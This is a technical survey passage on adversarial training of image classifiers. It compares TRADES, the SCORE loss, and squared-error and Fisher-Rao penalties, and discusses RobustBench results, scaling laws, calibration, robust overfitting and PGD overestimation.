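Pang and colleagues call this quantity the robust error, although it is an average divergence rather than a share of wrong answers. It also differs slightly from the usual objective, which searches for x′ after drawing a single label. They treat the two as equivalent for gradient training, but the searches can find different points when the label is uncertain.

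Suppose there are two photographs, equally common, and an attacker can turn either into the other. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. A perfect classifier returns these probabilities. Because the attacker can swap the photographs, its robust loss is the average of KL(r‖r′) in the two directions, which is 0.135. A classifier that returns (0.8, 0.2) for both photographs has a robust loss of 0.032. No classifier does better, because the loss compares each prediction with both true distributions, and the prediction with the lowest average KL divergence from them is their mean.

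TRADES has the same problem. The perfect classifier has a KL penalty of 0.135 and no excess clean loss, while the constant classifier has no penalty and an excess clean loss of 0.032. The constant classifier therefore has the lower total loss whenever β is above about 0.24, and β is usually set to 6.

Pang and colleagues trained a small network on the robust loss, using 60,000 training pairs with one-dimensional inputs. The network did not recover the true probabilities, even with so much data for such a simple problem.

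Real networks become smoother as they become more robust. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) measured the largest change in loss near each test image and found that the average fell as robustness increased. To show that the networks became too smooth, we would also need to know how much the true label probabilities change near each image.

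### SCORE, a robust loss with the truth as its minimum

The proposed remedy is the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, which compares the classifier with the truth at the same changed point:

SCORE = E[ max over x′ of KL(r′‖q) ]

The perfect classifier now has a loss of zero, and the constant classifier in the example has a loss of 0.037. SCORE still uses the worst point in the perturbation set, but it lets the prediction change wherever the true label distribution changes. The perturbation set therefore no longer has to be a small ball and could include any picture with a similar meaning.

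Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on photographs. The search for x′ needs the gradient of KL(r′‖q) with respect to the changed input, which is

Σ r′(y) { −∇log q(y) + log[r′(y)/q(y)] · ∇log r′(y) }

The network supplies q and its gradient, but a training set contains neither r′ nor its gradient. By Bayes' rule, ∇log r′(y) equals the gradient of the log-density of images with label y minus the gradient of the log-density of all images. Some image generators estimate such gradients, but Pang and colleagues found the estimates good enough to generate images and too noisy to train a classifier.

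### Bounding SCORE with the triangle inequality

They instead bounded SCORE using quantities that training can reach. The proof replaces KL divergence with a true distance D, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any changed input,

D(r′, q) ≤ D(r′, r) + D(r, q)

Take the largest value of each term over the perturbation set, then average over the data. The left side becomes SCORE, and the last term becomes the robust loss, both measured with D. The remaining term becomes

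C = E[ max over x′ of D(r, r′) ]

C measures how much the true label distribution changes within the perturbation set. It does not depend on the classifier. The inequality gives SCORE ≤ robust loss + C. Applying the triangle inequality to the other two sides of the triangle gives robust loss ≤ SCORE + C and C ≤ SCORE + robust loss. Together, these three results are Theorem 1 of the paper:

|robust loss − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ robust loss + C

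The upper bound justifies lowering the robust loss, which needs labels only at the clean inputs. The lower bound shows when to stop, because once the robust loss falls below C, SCORE must be at least C minus the robust loss. KL divergence cannot replace D in this proof because it does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

The two photographs show both effects. Their true distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), so C is 0.4 when D is the ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences.

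| Classifier | Robust loss, KL | SCORE, KL | Robust loss, ℓ1 | SCORE, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.135 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Constant (0.8, 0.2) | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The constant classifier's ℓ1 robust loss is 0.2 below C, and its SCORE is 0.2, the lowest value the theorem allows. The upper bound is much looser. It is 0.8 for the perfect classifier, whose SCORE is zero.

The theorem justifies minimising the same comparison between r and q with a different measure, but this does not remove the smoothing that motivated the theorem. Pang and colleagues chose squared error as the replacement, and the constant classifier also minimises it in this example, because the mean minimises the average squared error too. If squared error works better in practice, it must be for some other reason.

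### From Pinsker's inequality to overfitting

Pang and colleagues extend the theorem to increasing convex functions φ of a distance. By Jensen's inequality, applying φ to the average distance gives at most the average of φ(D), so

|SCORE − C| ≤ φ⁻¹( robust loss measured with φ(D) )

SCORE and C still use D itself. This version covers squared error, which is the square of the Euclidean distance, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root is a distance.

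It also brings KL divergence back in. Pinsker's inequality says that the squared ℓ1 distance is at most twice the KL divergence. With D as the ℓ1 distance and φ as the square,

|SCORE − C| ≤ √(2 × KL robust loss)

SCORE can therefore be zero only if the KL robust loss is at least C²/2. In the two-photograph example, this minimum is 0.08, well above the constant classifier's loss of 0.032.

The paper offers this as an explanation of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images rises during adversarial training and later falls. On this account, the network's predictions first approach the true probabilities, then become too smooth. In a simulation with the Euclidean distance, SCORE fell for about 100 steps, until the robust loss reached C at about 0.12, and then rose while the robust loss kept falling.

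The simulation supports the mechanism, but Pang and colleagues don't call the explanation conclusive. C is unknown for real photographs, so nobody can use it to decide when to stop training. The mechanism also works with unlimited data, whereas overfitting usually means a model has learned chance patterns in a limited training set. And SCORE can rise without any change in the predicted labels, while robust overfitting is a fall in the share of correct labels.

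*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) starts from the same mismatch but treats it as noise in the training labels. An attack changes the true label distribution, while the training set keeps the original label. In the paper's example, 90% of the labels for one photograph are "cat", but only 70% should be after the attack alters it. The paper proves that such a mismatch always implies label noise and uses this result to study robust overfitting.

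### Squared error in place of KL divergence

To choose a replacement, Pang and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training with eight losses on CIFAR-10, using the same ResNet-18 and three learning rates. The table shows six of the losses. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Loss | Learning rate 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 distance | 58.51%, 43.87% | 64.88%, 46.77% | 70.02%, 47.76% |
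| Euclidean distance | 75.91%, 52.16% | 77.98%, 52.74% | 78.45%, 51.13% |
| Square root of Jensen-Shannon | 53.06%, 40.08% | 55.27%, 41.86% | 68.50%, 46.49% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 79.41%, 51.75% | 81.27%, 51.85% | 80.12%, 49.10% |
| KL divergence | 82.74%, 53.02% | 83.21%, 51.52% | 82.65%, 47.45% |
| Squared error | 80.59%, 54.63% | 83.38%, 54.01% | 81.43%, 51.13% |

The true distances, which Theorem 1 covers, worked poorly for training, and their gradients help explain why. The next table gives the size of the gradient on the correct label's logit when there are two possible labels and the target is a hard label.

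| Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | ℓ1 distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.036 |

The ℓ1 distance pushes a prediction of 0.9 as hard as one of 0.1, so much of its effect is on images that the network already classifies well. Squared error, like KL divergence, pushes less on those images. Unlike KL divergence, it also has almost no effect on images that the network confidently misclassifies.

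This may be why squared error helps. Some of those images may be impossible to learn robustly, and KL divergence lets them dominate the updates. Robust statistics commonly uses losses that limit the influence of outliers in a similar way. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, study a family of such losses that includes cross-entropy at one setting and, up to a constant, squared error at another. They prove that, with enough data, minimising one of these losses recovers the true label probabilities, even though many different network weights give the same classifier. Their losses compare predictions with labels, whereas the TRADES penalty compares clean predictions with perturbed ones, so the theory does not apply directly to it.

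Pang and colleagues then tested squared error under AutoAttack, averaging five runs for each row:

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13% | 49.41% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |

In ordinary adversarial training, squared error raised robust accuracy by 1.0 points, several times the variation between runs. In TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by a clear 2.0 points, but the 0.3-point gain in robust accuracy could be noise, since the squared-error runs had a standard deviation of 0.35. Limiting the largest loss values added another 0.1 to 0.2 points of robust accuracy in both methods.

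Both arms used the same architecture, number of epochs and number of training attack steps, but they were tuned differently. Squared error used a learning rate of 0.05 and KL divergence used 0.1, and each arm's best checkpoint was selected using a PGD attack on its own loss. The different learning rates are reasonable, because in the earlier sweep KL divergence was most robust at 0.1 and squared error was more robust than KL divergence at every rate. Selecting checkpoints with PGD is riskier. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* advises against using unmodified TRADES as a baseline when there are many classes, because some runs mask their gradients, much as logit pairing did. AutoAttack corrects most of the resulting error in the final accuracy, but selection with PGD could still result in a poor checkpoint.

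### Is squared error just a weaker penalty?

Both TRADES arms used β = 6, but the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. In the running example, where the prediction moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the squared error is 0.18 and the KL divergence is 0.226. A weaker penalty would by itself raise clean accuracy.

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* is a better test because it varied the weight of the KL penalty and also trained with squared error, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 throughout. It treats KL divergence and squared error as Bregman divergences and examines which changes make either penalty easier to minimise.

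| Penalty | Weight | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3 | 83.62% | 46.92% |
| KL divergence | 6 | 81.45% | 48.04% |
| KL divergence | 9 | 79.42% | 48.53% |
| KL divergence, with entropy reward | 12 | 83.52% | 48.71% |
| KL divergence, in two steps | 6 | 83.20% | 48.82% |
| KL divergence, in two steps | 12 | 80.31% | 49.41% |
| Squared error | 4 | 83.94% | 49.04% |
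| Squared error, in two steps | 8 | 82.11% | 49.48% |

At weight 3, KL divergence gives clean accuracy close to that of squared error, but its robust accuracy is 2.1 points lower. No weight from 3 to 21 made plain KL divergence as robust as squared error, so a weaker penalty cannot explain all of squared error's advantage.

Two changes to the KL penalty recover most of the difference. One adds a reward for high entropy in the clean prediction, which discourages overconfidence. The other takes an image from partway through the attack and penalises the sum of two divergences, from the clean prediction to the intermediate one and from the intermediate one to the final one. When the intermediate prediction lies on the straight line between the other two, this sum is never larger than the direct divergence. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which excludes it from Theorem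 1 and makes this penalty easier to reduce.

Each change brings KL divergence within 0.8 points of squared error on clean accuracy and within 0.4 points on robust accuracy. The two-step penalty also makes squared error more robust. At their most robust settings, the two-step versions of KL divergence and squared error differ by only 0.07 points under AutoAttack, but squared error's clean accuracy is 1.8 points higher.

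### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the most probable label can stay the same when its probability changes. In the two-photograph example, the perfect and constant classifiers both predict "cat" every time, so they have the same clean and robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues accept that the correct label is constant within the perturbation set, so they keep the usual test of robust accuracy. They object to training a classifier to output a constant distribution because the label is constant.

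With only two labels, this kind of smoothing never requires a wrong answer if the network can represent any function. Suppose "cat" is the most probable label throughout the perturbation set of each cat photograph, but a classifier answers "dog" at some changed photograph. Raising its probability for "cat" to just over half would reduce the prediction's divergence from every true distribution that the robust loss compares it with. So although the smoothing distorts probabilities, any loss of accuracy must have another cause, such as a limited network or limited data.

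Distortion is also small if people agree almost completely about the original and altered photographs. C is then close to zero, and the robust loss and SCORE nearly coincide. This may be true of many CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius. The objection should matter more for ambiguous images and larger perturbation sets.

Even SCORE leaves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when data are limited. The argument that the true distribution is both accurate and robust is about averages over all possible data. When Pang and colleagues repeated their one-dimensional simulation with only six training pairs, SCORE came closer to the truth than the other losses but did not reach it.

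Results with more data are also less favourable to squared error than they first appear. Pang and colleagues used squared error in an existing TRADES-based method that trains on a million generated images. The table compares their results at β = 4 with the published KL results.

| Data and network | KL: clean, AutoAttack | Squared error: clean, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 85.97%, 60.73% | 88.10%, 61.51% |
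| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 86.94%, 63.58% | 88.57%, 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.18%, 30.81% | 62.08%, 31.40% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.46%, 33.49% | 63.99%, 33.65% |

The architectures match, but the squared-error networks trained for half as many epochs with smaller batches, which probably put them at a disadvantage. The choice of β, however, helped them. At β = 6, the smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 86.64% clean and 60.78% robust accuracy, much closer to the KL result. Without a matching sweep of β for KL divergence, we cannot tell how much of the gain in clean accuracy comes from squared error.

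KL-based training later took the lead on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with 20 million generated images exceeded 67% accuracy under AutoAttack, using either ordinary KL divergence or the Generalized KL loss. The extra data probably explain most of that lead, but the result shows that KL divergence does not prevent high robustness.

### Fisher-Rao distance

The case for the Fisher-Rao distance comes from geometry, not from over-smoothing. Close to a clean prediction, KL divergence behaves like half a squared distance, with the Fisher information as its measure of length. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, argue that a penalty should use the true distance between the predictions, since an attack can move them far apart. For two predictions p and q, this is

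d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σ √( p(i) q(i) )

The square roots of a prediction's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, because their squares add up to 1. The distance d is twice the length of the shortest arc between two such points. It is symmetric, never exceeds π and obeys the triangle inequality. In the running example, d is 0.726 and ½d² is 0.263, which lies between the two KL values, 0.226 and 0.311.

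Their method, FIRE, replaces the KL penalty in TRADES with d², both in the search for the perturbation and in the training loss. The new penalty still compares the clean prediction with the perturbed one, so a constant prediction minimizes it, as in TRADES. The table gives averages over five runs of a WRN-34-10. It also includes the squared Hellinger distance, 2 − 2 Σ √(p(i)q(i)).

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
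|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 85.84% | 50.47% | 59.62% | 25.89% |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 85.96% | 50.52% | 60.79% | 25.58% |
| Squared Fisher-Rao distance | 85.98% | 51.45% | 61.03% | 26.42% |

The KL divergence and FIRE runs used the same networks and training schedules, but the penalty weight was 6 for KL divergence and 12 for FIRE. Picot and colleagues chose 12 to match TRADES's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For small changes, d² is about twice the KL divergence, so with twice the weight, FIRE's penalty was about four times as strong.

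The baseline was also weak. Another TRADES run on CIFAR-10 in the same paper had 84.79% clean and 52.12% robust accuracy, which is 1.2 points below FIRE on clean accuracy and 0.7 points above it on robust accuracy. A sweep over penalty weights on ResNet-18 is more informative. KL divergence reached a higher peak robust accuracy than Fisher-Rao, 44.21% against 43.57%, but with lower clean accuracy, 78.69% against 81.23%. Where clean accuracy was above 80%, Fisher-Rao had up to one point more clean accuracy at the same robustness. These results support a small improvement in the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but not in peak robustness.

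The Hellinger result casts doubt on the geometric explanation. The squared Hellinger distance always increases with d, so both measures rank perturbed predictions in the same order of distance from the clean one. An exact search would therefore find the same worst point with either, yet their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 differ by 0.9 points. The difference must come from how steeply each penalty grows, how strongly it is weighted, or how well PGD maximizes it.

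*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry, but only to choose the perturbation. Wei and colleagues compute the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information, which VAT approximates by power iteration, from a small matrix with one row and one column per label. They then move each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the eigenvector, and train the network with ordinary cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images. They want to avoid "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the top label. The leading eigenvector doesn't rule these out, because its sign is arbitrary, as in VAT.

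### Combining KL divergence with squared error

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) combine KL divergence with squared error in *D2R*, which builds on LBGAT and its jointly trained guide network. They keep LBGAT's squared error and add a KL term between the guide's prediction on the clean input and the robust network's prediction on the perturbed input. They argue that squared error captures the overall gap between outputs, while KL divergence responds to small changes in probability.

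Another added term is the absolute difference between the KL divergences in the two directions, computed from the networks' predictions on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues intend it to bring these predictions together, but it can be zero even when the predictions disagree strongly. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both divergences are 1.758, so the term is zero.

The ablation used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Here α weights the KL term and β weights the difference term.

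| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 | 88.35% | 52.80% |
| α = 20, β = 1 | 86.48% | 53.52% |
| α = 30, β = 1 | 85.87% | 53.87% |
| α = 30, β = 20 | 86.00% | 54.04% |
| α = 30, β = 20, with the new attack | 85.68% | 54.65% |

The first three rows change only the KL weight. Increasing it from 0 to 30 raises robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.5. The last row also changes the training attack, which now searches for the largest divergence between the robust network's perturbed prediction and the guide's clean one. This change adds 0.6 points of robust accuracy, more than half as much as the KL term, so combining the losses does not account for all of the full method's lead over LBGAT.

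The gain from adding the KL term could come from the change in the penalty's shape or from the increase in its total strength, since a stronger penalty usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. A run with a larger weight on the squared error and no KL term would separate the two effects.

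## What classifiers trained this way are like

Replacing KL divergence with another measure usually changes robust accuracy by one or two percentage points. Since TRADES appeared in 2019, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by more than 20 points, and the current record network was trained with the TRADES loss almost unchanged.

### Robust accuracy now

The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only deterministic classifiers with usable gradients and no internal optimisation loop. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al.) explains that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) set the CIFAR-10 record, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) set the CIFAR-100 record.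 Both used TRADES with β = 5.

| Data and radius | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer, trained with a method named MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leaderboard does not list training losses, so it leaves open whether the ImageNet leaders use a KL penalty.

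These records are not recent. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard. Bunzel gives one of these entries, MeanSparse, a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would be the record, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%. They aim to report the best-known figure for each model, including results from attacks other than AutoAttack, which may explain the difference.

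Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of these models with that of ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture, and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the models had no exact match, and the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points for those that did. The best recent networks lose less. A WRN-28-10 from Wang and colleagues has 92.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for Bunzel's ordinary WRN-28-10. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 72.58% and 80.75%. But the robust networks also trained on millions of generated images, and the ordinary ones did not, so the gap might be wider with equal data.

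### Where the gain since 2019 came from

Most of the generated images come from diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting image. Researchers measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the images more closely resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues replaced the images from an older generator, DDPM, in an existing training procedure with images from a newer one, EDM. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart, but the FID falls from 3.17 to 1.97.

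| Network | Generated images | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (TRADES, 2019) | None | – | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, DDPM | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million, EDM | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million, EDM | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | – | 93.68% | 73.71% |

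Robust accuracy rises by 3.2 points from the second row to the third, where better images from EDM replace those from DDPM and the architecture, batch size and number of passes stay the same. Image quality may not account for the whole gain, because the EDM images also came with labels, whereas a classifier had to predict labels for the DDPM images. More images and longer training together add another 3.2 points.

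Network size has a slightly smaller effect than the fifth row suggests. With 1 million EDM images and the same training schedule, replacing WRN-28-10 with the larger WRN-70-16 raises robust accuracy from 63.35% to 65.54% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.65% to 38.69% on CIFAR-100.

A "pass" here always means 50,000 images, however many have been generated, so extra images do not make a pass slower. But 2,000 passes process 100 million images, ten times as many as the 200 passes common in work without generated data. Part of the improvement credited to generated images therefore comes from longer training, which they make possible by preventing the robust overfitting described below.

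During training, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, then updates the network to do well even with the shifted weights. On the WRN-34-10 architecture, Croce and colleagues list 56.17% robust accuracy for AWP, 3.1 points more than for the original TRADES network. The advantage is smaller among WRN-28-10 networks trained with extra photographs, where AWP has 60.04% robust accuracy and robust self-training has 59.53%. In that comparison, AWP is 1.4 points less accurate on clean images.

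Changes to the loss have contributed far less. With generated images, the Generalized KL loss added only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data could eventually solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the test loss, which was the TRADES loss itself:

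loss = A/Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᶜ/Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵈ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third term remains no matter how large the network and training set become, though better images make it smaller.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the fitted curve to train a network about a third the size of an earlier leader. It gained about a point of robust accuracy with the same amount of computation. But even with perfect images and unlimited computation, the curve levels off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10²¹. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could be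 badly wrong, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, training would still take about three years on all those processors.

People don't reach 100% accuracy either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record network. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of such images. For example, one altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse. The leaderboard still counts a network's answer as wrong if it matches people's answers instead of the original label, so the scores understate how close the best networks are to human performance.

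The objection that robust training smooths too much may apply even to CIFAR-10. If people's answers for some images change within a radius of 8/255, then penalizing any change in prediction within that ball is wrong for those images.

Later researchers looked for gains that don't depend on sheer quantity. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to align their internal representations with those of a diffusion model, which were themselves partly robust. This improved adversarial training across several data sets. Scaling may work differently outside image classification. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

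### Confidence and calibration

The TRADES loss gives a reason to expect cautious predictions. In the running example, a perturbation moves the prediction for a cat photograph from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4). Suppose training can only multiply all the logits by a constant s. The table compares the loss in ordinary adversarial training with the TRADES loss at β = 6.

| s | Clean probability of "cat" | Perturbed probability of "cat" | Ordinary adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
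|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.655 | 0.591 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 1.463 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.88 | 0.124 | 0.741 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.103 |

The ordinary loss decreases throughout the table, so training keeps making the classifier more confident. The TRADES loss has a local minimum at s = 0.19, then rises to about 1.90 before falling again. Gradient descent from small logits would stop at this minimum, where the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.60. With β = 1, the minimum is much shallower and lies close to the original 0.9.

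A real network can also lower the penalty, at any level of confidence, by becoming less sensitive to the perturbation. Both losses also penalize large logits on images that the network gets wrong. The example therefore shows only the direction of a large β's effect.

A classifier can have low confidence and still be well calibrated. Good calibration means that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 are correct. Consider again the two photographs whose true probabilities of "cat" are 0.9 and 0.7. A classifier that returns 0.8 for both is perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about each photograph. A calibration test can therefore miss over-smoothing. Uniform underconfidence is easier to correct, because an engineer can multiply the logits by a constant after training. This does not change any predicted label, so clean accuracy and true robust accuracy stay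 the same.

### Distance to the boundary and internal features

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives an upper limit on the share of correctly classified images that lie more than 8/255 from the decision boundary. The limit is 63% for the 2019 TRADES network on CIFAR-10, 79% for the current record network, and 57% for the CIFAR-100 leader. The true shares may be lower because AutoAttack can miss an adversarial example.

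The networks also differ in their features, the numbers that the earlier layers produce for each image and the last layer uses to compute logits. Late in ordinary training, the features of all training images in a class gather tightly around their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse.

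*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* compares three kinds of training on CIFAR-10, using two architectures and 400 passes through the data. After ordinary training, a small attack moves an image's features from their own cluster almost exactly to the direction of another class's cluster. After ordinary adversarial training, clean and perturbed images form the same set of clusters, but the perturbed images scatter more widely around the cluster averages.

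TRADES with β = 6 did not produce this pattern. It fitted the training set as well as ordinary adversarial training, with both terms of its loss close to zero, but the measured departure from collapse was about ten times as large, and the class averages did not approach equal angles. The researchers concluded that a network can be robust without neural collapse. They did not identify the cause, but one possibility is that ordinary adversarial training pulls the features of perturbed images directly towards the correct label, while for these images TRADES only trains the network to match its prediction on the clean image, which it can do with many arrangements of features.

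The pattern reflects how a network fits its training data more than how well it performs. On test images, collapse does not occur even after ordinary training, and robustly trained networks are even further from it.

### Robust overfitting

Late in training, robust accuracy falls on test images but keeps rising on training images. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* gives AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 networks at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. Some of these results include temporal ensembling, a remedy for the decline.

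| Data | Method | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, with temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.61% | 23.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, with temporal ensembling | 25.27% | 24.55% |
| SVHN | Ordinary adversarial training | 46.61% | 38.24% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 40.36% | 38.88% |
| SVHN | TRADES, with temporal ensembling | 51.45% | 50.16% |

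On SVHN, TRADES loses 1.5 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, compared with 8.4 for ordinary adversarial training. Its lower peak largely offsets this advantage, because the best TRADES checkpoint is 6.3 points less robust than the best from adversarial training.

The researchers attribute robust overfitting to hard labels, which assign all the probability to one class. Some training images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so the prediction for their worst perturbed versions should be uncertain. Late in training, the network memorises the unsuitable hard labels for these images and becomes less robust on new ones. Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation radius was small, where hard labels fit better. Two networks trained from different random seeds also ranked the training images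 by difficulty in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images rather than from a particular training run.

SCORE also explains overfitting as starting from a mismatch between the training target and the truth, but its explanation applies even with unlimited data. The memorisation account explains more naturally why extra images help. Wang and colleagues found that EDM images eliminated robust overfitting in TRADES and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

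Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises the squared distance between that average and the current prediction on the perturbed image. For a difficult image, the average stays uncertain, which discourages the network from becoming certain about it late in training. Other ways of softening the targets help by different amounts. In ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, spreading a little of every label's probability over the wrong classes still left a fall of 4.6 points, while self-adaptive training reduced the fall to 0.5.

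### Training on random labels

The same researchers tested how much these methods can memorise by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. A network can fit random labels only by memorising the label of each image. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, both clean and perturbed. Ordinary adversarial training failed to converge, whatever architecture, optimiser, radius or number of attack steps the researchers tried.

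Since TRADES succeeded with the same network, a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to unstable gradients. Suppose that moving an image by up to ε changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters by at most Kε. Two nearly identical sets of parameters have nearly identical gradients on the clean image. But the worst perturbation may be on one side of the ε-ball around the image for the first set and on the other side for the second, so the adversarial gradients can differ by up to a further 2Kε. This extra difference need not shrink as the two sets get closer, so successive updates can keep moving the parameters in conflicting directions.

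TRADES avoids this at first because the clean cross-entropy dominates its early updates. Clean training accuracy rose during the first 25 passes while robust accuracy barely changed, and the KL penalty then extended the memorised answers to the perturbed images. To check this explanation, the researchers started ordinary adversarial training on the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss. This network also fitted the random labels.

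High robust accuracy on the training set is therefore no evidence that a TRADES network has learned anything general. Several proposed measures of network complexity were no more reliable, since some were lower for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true ones. The most reliable measure was how much the adversarial loss changes when the weights change, which AWP is designed to reduce.

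### When PGD overstates robustness

Some TRADES networks look robust to PGD but not to AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* documents this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100. Two runs with the same settings and different random seeds gave these accuracies:

| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Gradient-free attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
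| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

An engineer who relied on PGD would choose the unstable network, which is only half as robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free attack, one of AutoAttack's four components, reveals the cause. It has less information than PGD, so if it does much better, the network's gradients must be misleading.

A network can lower the KL penalty in two ways. The intended way is to make its predictions stable throughout the perturbation set. The other is to make the loss surface so uneven that following the local gradient no longer leads PGD to the point where the divergence is largest. This also lowers the penalty, because training measures the divergence only at the points PGD finds.

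Several measurements fit this explanation. When a run became unstable, accuracy on the perturbed training images rose above accuracy on the clean ones, so the attack was helping the classifier. At the same time, the gradients of the KL term jumped, while those of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. The researchers also used the gradient at the end point of the search to estimate how much further the loss could rise elsewhere in the perturbation set. This estimate is zero when the search has converged, and it rose sharply in unstable runs.

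The problem depends strongly on the settings. The researchers counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under the gradient-free attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs with a batch size of 256.

| β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

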